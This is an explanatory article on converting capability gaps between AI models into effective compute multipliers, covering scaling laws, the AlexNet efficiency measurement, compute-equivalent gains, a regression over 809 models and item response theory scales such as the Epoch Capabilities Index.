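# Expressing capability differences between AI models as effective compute multipliers

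## What an effective compute multiplier measures

An effective compute multiplier expresses the difference in capability between two AI models as a factor of computation. Suppose model A scores 58% on a test and model B scores 71%. An analyst might estimate that A's developers, without changing their methods, would have needed about twelve times as much computation to reach B's score. Forecasters use such figures to project AI progress, companies write them into safety policies, and analysts of export controls use them to estimate how much a chip shortage holds a developer back. The conversion relies on models improving in a regular way as they grow, and it usually also involves a comparison with a model that nobody has trained.

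### Training compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approximation to explain why extra data requires more compute, just as extra parameters do. By this rule, training a model with 17 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. This figure does not depend on the speed or price of the chips.

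A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage that the model gets right.

What connects the two is the scaling law, an empirical formula for how performance changes with the resources spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of language models, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form of the law is

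L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The exponent α tends to be small for language models, so it takes a large factor of compute to buy a modest reduction in loss. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, twelve times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%. This is worth remembering whenever a large multiplier appears: twelve times the compute does not mean a model twelve times as good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that different experimental regimes can have different slopes, and treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

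Benchmark scores follow scaling laws less closely than loss does. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes extending the laws to benchmarks as "substantially noisier and less reliable". Within a single training recipe, however, the pattern can be quite regular. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 training experiments at Apple and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. Among models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in training compute. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about two percentage points. An effective compute multiplier is derived by using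 such a curve in reverse, to find the compute that the recipe needs to reach a given score.

### The AlexNet measurement

The idea grew out of work on image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance constant and measured how the compute needed to reach it had fallen. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. Their copy of AlexNet scored 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They then took openly available versions of newer networks, trained most of them from scratch, and counted the operations each one needed to match that score.

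By 2019 the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44. AlexNet went through the training images 90 times, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in the comparison, needed four passes at 0.39 billion operations per image. That is about 22 times fewer passes, with about half the operations in each.

The 44-fold gain in image recognition is a rough figure because it depends on training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that stopping there would have cut the gain to 30-fold. They also lowered the learning rate more smoothly when training the newer networks, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four while barely affecting final accuracy. The gain also varies by task. For English-to-French translation, they estimated a 61-fold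 reduction in training compute in only three years.

Still, the factor of 44 is an observation, because both networks actually reached the target and the researchers could count the operations. It measures how much less compute a new recipe needs to reach an old level of performance.

### The model nobody trained

Effective compute is the amount of compute an old training recipe would need to reach a new level of capability. Hernandez and Brown defined it by imagining that someone "scales up" the models of 2012 until they match the capabilities of 2018. Their definition of scaling up allows more compute, the additional parameters that come with it, enough extra data to keep the model from merely memorising its examples, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

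Holding the recipe fixed matters because a real team given a thousand times more compute in 2012 would have run into problems and invented ways around them, which would have changed its recipe. Hernandez and Brown first considered what an elite team of the time could have done with a large amount of compute, but they gave up the idea because nobody can observe the answer. A fixed recipe makes the question better defined, though the large training run is still hypothetical.

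There are two ways to fill the gap. One is to train the old recipe at several affordable sizes, fit a scaling law, and extend the curve to the target capability. Hernandez and Brown suggested this for comparisons too expensive to run. The other is to measure the gain at a level both recipes can reach, as with AlexNet, and assume that the same factor holds at higher levels. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, illustrates this assumption with a line that shows capability rising with training compute. A better recipe shifts the whole line to the left. The factor is the same at every level only if the old and new lines are parallel; otherwise it depends on where the analyst measures it.

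Some comparisons don't yield a meaningful multiplier. Hernandez and Brown considered scaling up DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They thought this could easily have taken a thousand times more compute or beyond. In other cases, the calculation gives an astronomical number with little meaning. For such cases, they recommended looking at the whole scaling curve instead of a single factor taken from it.

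### Ratio, multiplier and yearly rate

Three different numbers circulate under names like "compute multiplier", and confusing them can change a conclusion by an order of magnitude.

The effective compute ratio describes the whole capability gap between two models. It is the factor by which a reference recipe's training compute would have to grow to move from model A's capability to model B's. The efficiency multiplier is the part of that gap which compute does not explain:

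efficiency multiplier = effective compute ratio ÷ (B's actual training compute ÷ A's actual training compute)

A yearly rate spreads an efficiency multiplier over the time between the two models.

The effective compute ratio between two models can differ greatly from the efficiency multiplier, as an invented example shows. Model A was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A curve fitted to A and smaller models trained with the same recipe, extrapolated to more compute, reaches model B's score at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the effective compute ratio is 12. B was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as A, so the efficiency multiplier is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. Better architecture, better data, better tuning, or training on another model's outputs could each have contributed to this multiplier, and the calculation does not separate their effects. A multiplier of 4 means efficiency grew by a factor of 2 a year if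 B came out two years after A, or 16 a year if B came out six months after A.

The effective compute ratio of 12 includes the effect of B's extra chips, so it doesn't show that B's developers have methods twelve times better. A more capable model can also be less efficient, with an efficiency multiplier below one. If B's developers had used 24 times A's compute to get the same score, the effective compute ratio would still be 12, but the efficiency multiplier would be one half.

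Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency that their AlexNet measurement showed over the same period (the 44 includes a further advance in 2019). These three figures correspond to the 12, 3 and 4 in the example. They described the estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper, with good reason, since they measured the 25 on image recognition at AlexNet's level and applied it to far larger systems, including ones for games and language. On balance they thought 25 was too low, because translation had improved faster and because the first appearance of a new capability may itself involve an unmeasured gain of 100-fold or more. Their full result of 44 over seven years is a gain of about 1.7 times a year,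 or a doubling every 16 months.

Published definitions refer to different quantities. Anthropic's safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), uses an effective compute ratio. It defines an effective compute increase of K as an improvement equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how language models encode word order, reports efficiency multipliers, which it calls "compute multipliers". Each is the compute the standard method needs divided by the compute the new variant used to reach the same loss. A developer who quadrupled training compute and changed nothing else would report a 4 under Anthropic's definition and a 1 under *LeRoPE*'s.

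A closely related term, compute-equivalent gain, usually applies to a single technique. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C) such that training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) FLOP matches training with the old one on C FLOP. The gain can therefore change with scale, and a single published multiplier is the value of f at one chosen amount of compute.

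All these factors multiply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a baseline year in which compute grows 3-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than the 18-fold a reader might expect.

### Why compute serves as the unit

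Equal gaps in benchmark scores can represent unequal differences in capability. Hernandez and Brown point out that moving from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than moving from 89% to 94%, though both are five-point gains. The first improvement removes nearly all the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half. There is also no fixed way to convert a five-point gain on one benchmark into points on another.

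Combining many benchmarks into one scale makes models easier to compare, but the resulting number is no easier to interpret. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale and acknowledged that it is unclear what GPT-5's score of around 2.6 means. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index and calls a value on that index "an abstract number". Ho and colleagues tried expressing scores in other terms, such as the number of jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. They found the jumps vague and the link to task length fairly speculative.

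Compute is attractive by comparison because people can act on it. A company can buy it, a forecaster can extrapolate its growth from years of records, and a government can restrict the chips that supply it. A developer can also use it to decide when a model needs closer testing. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic ran a preliminary check on new models, and a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains was enough to require a comprehensive assessment. In the same document, Anthropic describes the concept as fairly new and reserves the right to replace it.

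### From a score to a ratio

The conversion itself takes four steps.

1. **Score.** The analyst collects benchmark results for both models, ideally under the same conditions, since results shift with the prompt, the software around the model and the computation it may spend on each answer.
2. **Common scale.** Raw percentages become values on a capability scale. With one benchmark this may need only a formula that stretches the ends of the percentage range. With many, a statistical model has to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.
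3. **Reference curve.** The analyst takes a reference family, meaning models trained with one recipe at several sizes, and fits the relation between training compute and capability. Such families are scarce in public data: Ho and colleagues had enough results for three, all from Meta's Llama series.
4. **Ratio.** The curve gives the compute at which the reference recipe reaches each model's capability, and dividing one by the other gives the effective compute ratio. If the actual training compute of both models is known, a second division gives the efficiency multiplier.

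Small errors in the early steps become larger by the last one. Analysts commonly assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which means the compute ratio grows exponentially with the capability gap. In the invented example, overstating the gap by 10% would raise the ratio from 12 to 15, and overstating it by 50% would raise it to 42.

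## Reading a multiplier from a single benchmark

The conversion is simplest with one benchmark, because the analyst then has no results from different tests to combine.

### Fitting a curve and reading it backwards

The analyst plots each member of the reference family on a chart, with the logarithm of training compute along the bottom and the score up the side, and fits a line through the points. The vertical scale is usually log-odds rather than percentages. For a score S, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(S / (1 − S)), and the line is

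ln(S / (1 − S)) = a + k · log₁₀ C

where C is training compute and a sets the height of the line. The compute slope k is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. Solving this equation for C gives the compute at which the recipe reaches any chosen score. When the analyst divides the figure for model B by the figure for model A, the constant a cancels:

effective compute ratio = 10^((L_B − L_A) / k)

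where L_A and L_B are the two models' log-odds.

The invented models with scores of 58% and 71% have log-odds of 0.32 and 0.90. If the slope k is 0.53, the gap of 0.57 corresponds to 1.08 tenfold steps of compute, which is a ratio of 10^1.08, or 12. The same two scores would give a ratio of 27 with a slope of 0.4 and 6.6 with a slope of 0.7. Because the slope is in the exponent, it usually affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

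Models rarely lie exactly on their family's line. Suppose A scores 0.1 below it in log-odds. Dividing by A's actual compute, instead of the compute at which the line reaches A's score, then lowers the multiplier by a factor of about 1.5.

Researchers who can train their own models often fit a curve of accuracy against compute for each recipe. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this to compare ways of selecting training text. At each accuracy level that both curves reach, the multiplier is the baseline's compute divided by the new method's compute. The method with the highest average multiplier selected training text for its similarity to the evaluation benchmarks. A multiplier from one benchmark can therefore reflect preparation for that benchmark as well as a generally better recipe.

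### What log-odds fix, and where they fail

Percentage scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they flatten out in an S-shape, while a straight line fitted to them eventually passes 100%. Converting the scores to log-odds turns the S into a straight line. It also stretches the ends of the range, which fits the intuition that the last few points are the hardest. Hernandez and Brown contrasted two five-point gains, from 89% to 94% and from 94.99% to 99.99%. In log-odds, these gains are 0.66 and 6.3.

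Other formulas have the same motivation. *InfiX-V1* (2026) assumes that the compute cost of a further point rises both with the compute already spent and as the remaining error shrinks:

dC/dS = C / (α(1 − S)), which integrates to C = K(1 − S)^(−1/α)

Here α controls how fast the required compute grows, and K depends only on the training recipe. A recipe with half the K needs half the compute at every score, so the ratio of two K values is an efficiency multiplier. This multiplier is the same at every score only because the formula is written that way.

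Suppose an analyst adjusts three formulas until each gives a ratio of 12 for a rise from 58% to 71%. They then disagree about the next 13 points:

| Assumed curve | 58% to 71% | 71% to 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage score rises linearly with log compute | 12 | 12 |
| Log-odds rise linearly with log compute | 12 | 27 |
| *InfiX-V1* formula | 12 | 54 |

Only reference models that score above 71% could show which curve is right. If the family has none, the analyst's choice of curve determines the multiplier.

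Near 100%, no formula gives a very reliable multiplier. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that makes ten errors scores 99% and one that makes five scores 99.5%. With a slope of 0.53, that five-question difference corresponds to a factor of 21 in compute, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for all of it. In the middle of the range, five questions correspond to about 9% more compute. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so no multiplier can be calculated from it.

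The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, which for multiple-choice tests is the guessing rate. Random guessing scores about 25% when each question has four options. The usual correction is (S − g) / (1 − g), where g is the guessing rate. It turns 25% into zero, which has no finite log-odds, and lower scores into negative numbers, for which log-odds are undefined. A rise from 26% to 27% becomes a rise from 1.3% to 2.7% after correction. With the same slope of 0.53, that one point corresponds to a multiplier of about 22. The analyst has to correct the reference family's scores in the same way before fitting the line.

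### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as giving it a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. These techniques help with different tasks, so the paper used training compute as a common unit.

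The calculation starts with the performance of a model trained with compute C. The analyst adds the technique, measures the new performance, and estimates the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match it. The gain is C′/C. This definition assumes compute-optimal training for every model, meaning that no smaller amount of compute could have given the same performance. It builds on work by Hilton and colleagues on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which described a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least training compute needed to match the model's performance.

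The group relied on published results and ran no experiments of its own. It often used a shortcut that needs no curve. If a small model with the technique outperforms a larger model without it, the gain is greater than the ratio of their training compute. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, despite having a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

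Another technique is to train a second model, a verifier, to rate 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem so that the best one can be submitted. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain in effective compute of more than 26 times. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering a question with it took about 200 times as much compute as before.

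Where the shortcut failed, the group sometimes used a fitted line. In the published results, verifiers trained on human checks of each reasoning step improved scores by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with log compute, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a typical gain of 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. Each technique's one-time cost was below 10% of the cost of pre-training (the main training run), and often below 0.1%.

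Some of the fitted estimates the group published make no sense. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model with further training on scientific papers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fitted line gave a gain of 1,700 for that training. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimate rose to 1,200,000. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the corresponding estimates were 5 and 6. The direct comparison on MATH supports only a gain of more than 67, because the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model with 67 times as many parameters.

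The opposite failure appeared with chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages a model to write out its reasoning. PaLM's results implied a gain of about 9 on some maths tests. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models and different tests, and found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, Aqua, the gain came out at 0.05, which would mean that the technique made performance worse. But the larger of the two reference models had scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted slope was negative.

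Both failures come from dividing by the slope. If extra compute barely improves a score, any technique that does improve it appears to be worth an enormous amount of compute. The group names this as a main pitfall, because a high gain can mean either that the technique is good or that scaling is useless for that test. If a plain model cannot do the task at any size, the multiplier is meaningless, which is why several of the AI agents in their survey have no estimate.

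They admit other weaknesses too. PaLM's largest model had too little training data for its size, which exaggerated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Two of their 13 estimates compare models from different families. Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it on tasks where it works well. The gain can also change with the size of the model, as the later definition by Gundlach and colleagues allows, in which case the estimate depends on whether the analyst matches the enhanced model's score or the plain model's. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any individual estimate but thought the collection informative. That seems fair for the claim that inexpensive techniques can improve a model as much as several times more training compute would. Multiplying the gains together would be a mistake, since the group expected diminishing returns from combining the techniques.

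### One regression for 809 models

A reference family is hard to find for most commercial models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated a single slope from 809 models made by many developers between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with scores corrected for guessing. They calculated training compute with the 6ND rule and excluded reasoning models, which spend extra computation on each answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold.

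Their regression is

log-odds = constant + slope × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures what one company does better or worse than the baseline of small developers, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Across the full sample the slope is 0.789, so tenfold more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

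Any effect in this equation converts into a compute factor. Multiplying compute by M adds slope × log₁₀ M to the log-odds. Setting that equal to the effect and solving gives

M = 10^(effect / slope)

For the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, the effect is 0.692 relative to the first period, which ended in September 2023. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives 7.5, so an average developer would have needed 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last to reach the same score. The middle period's effect is slightly higher, at 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress after the middle of 2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the last period's effect is only 0.307, a factor of about 2.2, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 7.5 is therefore a weak basis for a yearly rate.

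The developer effects range widely. DeepSeek comes out 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, although its effect is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Microsoft comes out 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure depends heavily on the slope. Its effect is 1.407, which divided by the slope of 0.789 is 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60. With the effect unchanged, raising the slope by one standard error (0.192) reduces the factor to 27, and lowering it by the same amount increases the factor to 227.

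The slope also differs between small and large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, they found a slope of 1.096 for the smaller half and 0.467 for the larger half. An effect of 1.407 would mean a factor of about 19 with the first slope and about 1,000 with the second.

These two figures only illustrate sensitivity, because the study re-estimated the developer effects in each half and the halves contain no small developers to serve as a baseline. Microsoft's effect becomes −0.448 among the smaller models and 2.485 among the larger ones. Converted with the matching slopes, these are factors of about 0.4 and 200,000, apparently relative to Nvidia, the only major developer for which the split samples report no effect in either half. The second factor is not credible and results from dividing a large effect by a shallow slope.

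Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. This is a gap of about 1.3 in log-odds, roughly the difference between scores of 50% and 78%. Some of the gap must reflect real differences in training, but it also includes errors in the compute estimates. In addition, hundreds of the 809 models are modified versions of a smaller set of base models. Each version is given its base model's compute figure, so any difference in score between versions of the same base model counts as a difference in efficiency.

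Rerunning the analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH collection, raised the estimate of shared progress from 7.5 to 11 times and the spread between individual models from 41 to 186 times. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. The models and methods were largely the same, so most of the increase came from the change of benchmark. The choice of benchmark also affects estimates well outside mathematics.

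### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

The study's most quoted finding is that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier (among the highest-scoring models). Training compute accounts for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of that of the best model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These shares describe each model's level of performance. The gain between the two models has to be calculated separately, using data in the study's tables.

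Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% after correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gap of about 2.5 in log-odds. Dividing by 0.789 gives 3.2 tenfold steps, or an effective compute ratio near 1,500. The study's estimates of training compute are 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is about 5,000 times as much. The efficiency multiplier is 1,500 / 5,000, or 0.3.

Taken literally, this result means that OpenAI got less out of each operation in 2025 than Meta did in 2023. In the regression, the shortfall comes from GPT-4.5 itself. Shared progress and OpenAI's developer effect both favour GPT-4.5, but its remainder is 1.3 log-odds worse than Llama 2's, equivalent to a factor of about 44 in compute.

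A simpler explanation is that the compute figure is too high. When GPT-4.5 was released, the newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture or training data. For models with undisclosed details, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as substantially uncertain. The site's *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters.

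Hardware evidence points to a much smaller training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak at the usual precision, the run would total between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at peak speed, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would reach only a little over a third of 10^27.6 FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that even a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need at least 200,000 chips, and he did not expect one until 2027.

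With the hardware-based range, GPT-4.5 used roughly 160 to 720 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and the efficiency multiplier rises to between about 2 and 10, which turns the apparent loss of efficiency into a gain. The larger conclusion about scale holds up better, since extra compute would still explain between 1.7 and 2.3 of the 2.5 log-odds.

Mertens and colleagues also reran their analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. DeepSeek V3 is then the top model in the last period, with a score of 73.2% and 10^25.8 FLOP. The printed breakdown for this pair contains an error, since its parts add up to 1.2 but the printed total is 2.5. The two scores differ by 1.8 log-odds, which gives an effective compute ratio of about 220 at the original slope, while actual compute increased 80-fold.

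| Comparison | Effective compute ratio | Actual compute ratio | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, study's compute estimate | 1,500 | 5,000 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, hardware-based estimate | 1,500 | 160–720 | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 | 220 | 80 | 2.7 |
| Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B | 1.3 | 0.02 | about 70 |

The last row compares two models with nearly equal scores. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth of the compute. Because the scores are so close, the choice of slope makes little difference, and the slopes from the two halves of the sample give multipliers between about 60 and 80. As with AlexNet, both models reached the score level being compared. The compute figures need care because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model, and the 10^21.4 FLOP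 excludes that model's training.

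## Putting many benchmarks on one capability scale

Most models that analysts want to compare are much further apart in capability than Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B, and a single benchmark measures large gaps badly. Ho and colleagues give an example from each end of the range. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is substantially more capable. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, so it would not separate them either.

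Models usually score in the middle of a benchmark's range for only a short time. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common on which both score between, say, 10% and 90%. Analysts can still compare the two if other models took both the older and newer tests.

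### Item response theory

Educational testers face the same problem when students sit different exams. Their solution is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together from the answers. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

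where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. In log-odds the formula is just θ − b.

The two-parameter model multiplies this difference by a discrimination a, so the log-odds become a(θ − b). A question with higher discrimination more sharply separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it. A test-taker half a unit above the difficulty has a 56% chance of answering correctly if the discrimination is 0.5, and an 82% chance if it is 3.

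A third parameter can add a floor for guessing. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the fitted floor in tests of people is often below the chance rate, which means weak test-takers can do worse than random guessing.

The choice of version affects what counts as ability. In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains everything the data reveal about a test-taker's ability. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* gives this as one reason for the model's special status. In the two-parameter model, it also matters which questions the test-taker got right, so two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out.

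The difference can be small in practice. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both versions to public results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that AI coding agents try to fix. The two-parameter model fit the 166 runs better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at .995.

### Two models with no test in common

To see how the linking works, suppose an old model was run only on Test 1, a new model only on Test 2, and a third model on both.

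| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | – | 73% |

Suppose first that both tests follow the one-parameter formula, and set the difficulty of Test 1 to 0. Old's score of 50% puts its ability at 0. Middle's 88% is about 2 in log-odds, so its ability is about 2. On Test 2, Middle's 27% is about −1 in log-odds, so the test's difficulty is about 3, one unit above Middle's ability. New's 73% is about +1, so its ability is about 4, one unit above the test's difficulty.

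New is therefore four units above Old, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that New would score 98% on Test 1 and Old would score 5% on Test 2, so neither test alone would have measured this gap well.

This answer assumes that both tests have the same slope. If scores on Test 2 rise twice as fast with ability, its difficulty is 2.5 and New's ability is 3. Middle's results fit either slope, so finding the right one requires a second model that took both tests. Suppose another model scored 95% on Test 1 and 73% on Test 2. Its log-odds are about one unit above Middle's on Test 1 and two units above on Test 2, so the slope of Test 2 is about 2. New matched this model's score on Test 2, so New's ability is about 3.

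Peculiarities of the shared models also affect the link. If Middle's developer had prepared it for tasks like those in Test 2 and raised its score from 27% to 38%, Test 2 would look half a unit easier. In the one-parameter version, New's estimated ability would then fall from 4 to 3.5, even though its answers hadn't changed.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues applied the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

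score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb quickly once a model reaches that level. The formula does not use training compute or release dates. This helps with the later conversion because a scale built from compute figures could not provide independent evidence about how capability depends on compute.

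The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On average, there are seven scores per model and 35 per benchmark. The dataset excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to link the benchmarks together. It also excludes agent systems built around a particular benchmark.

Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions. The other scores come from outside sources, where the prompts and the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can differ from model to model. Some of a model's measured capability may therefore be due to its scaffold. Bulut estimated the scaffold's share on SWE-bench Verified from 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold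 for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. These estimates are very uncertain because the runs covered only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%.

To fit the formula, Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusted the values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty discourages extreme estimates where few scores constrain them. Even so, they think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any models have reached the steep part of those benchmarks' curves.

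The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The group therefore fixed both by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Another anchor would change the numbers but leave the ratios between gaps nearly the same. The unit cancels when an analyst divides a capability gap by the compute slope, provided that both come from the same fit.

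The table lists some of the fitted capabilities and the WinoGrande scores that the formula implies for them. The last column shows the implied scores on an invented, harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 86% | 6% |
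| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% |
| o1-high | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| o3-high | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

GPT-5-high is GPT-5 run at the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. On WinoGrande, it and GPT-4.5 are four points apart, a difference that a change of prompt could produce. On the harder benchmark they are almost 50 points apart, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score close to zero. The joint fit draws on whichever benchmarks separate a given pair of models.

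The formula fits the data reasonably well, explaining on average 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Some models do much better or worse on particular benchmarks than a single capability number predicts.

The S-curve itself has weaker support. The group also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in all scores against 86.4% for the S-curve. With one benchmark, choosing between the two can change a multiplier several times over. Combining benchmarks should reduce the problem, because most models score near the middle of the range on at least some tests, and the line and the S-curve nearly coincide there. The newest and most capable models benefit least, since fewer tests are hard enough to give them middling scores.

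### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI keeps a version of this scale up to date, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and Epoch AI listed 41 in June 2026.

The index uses the same formula, but Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, instead of one benchmark. On the 2025 paper's scale, GPT-5-high was 0.84 above the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the October version, so one unit in the paper corresponds to very roughly 24 to 29 index points. Combining a gap from the index with the compute slope from the paper, without converting units, would greatly inflate the multiplier.

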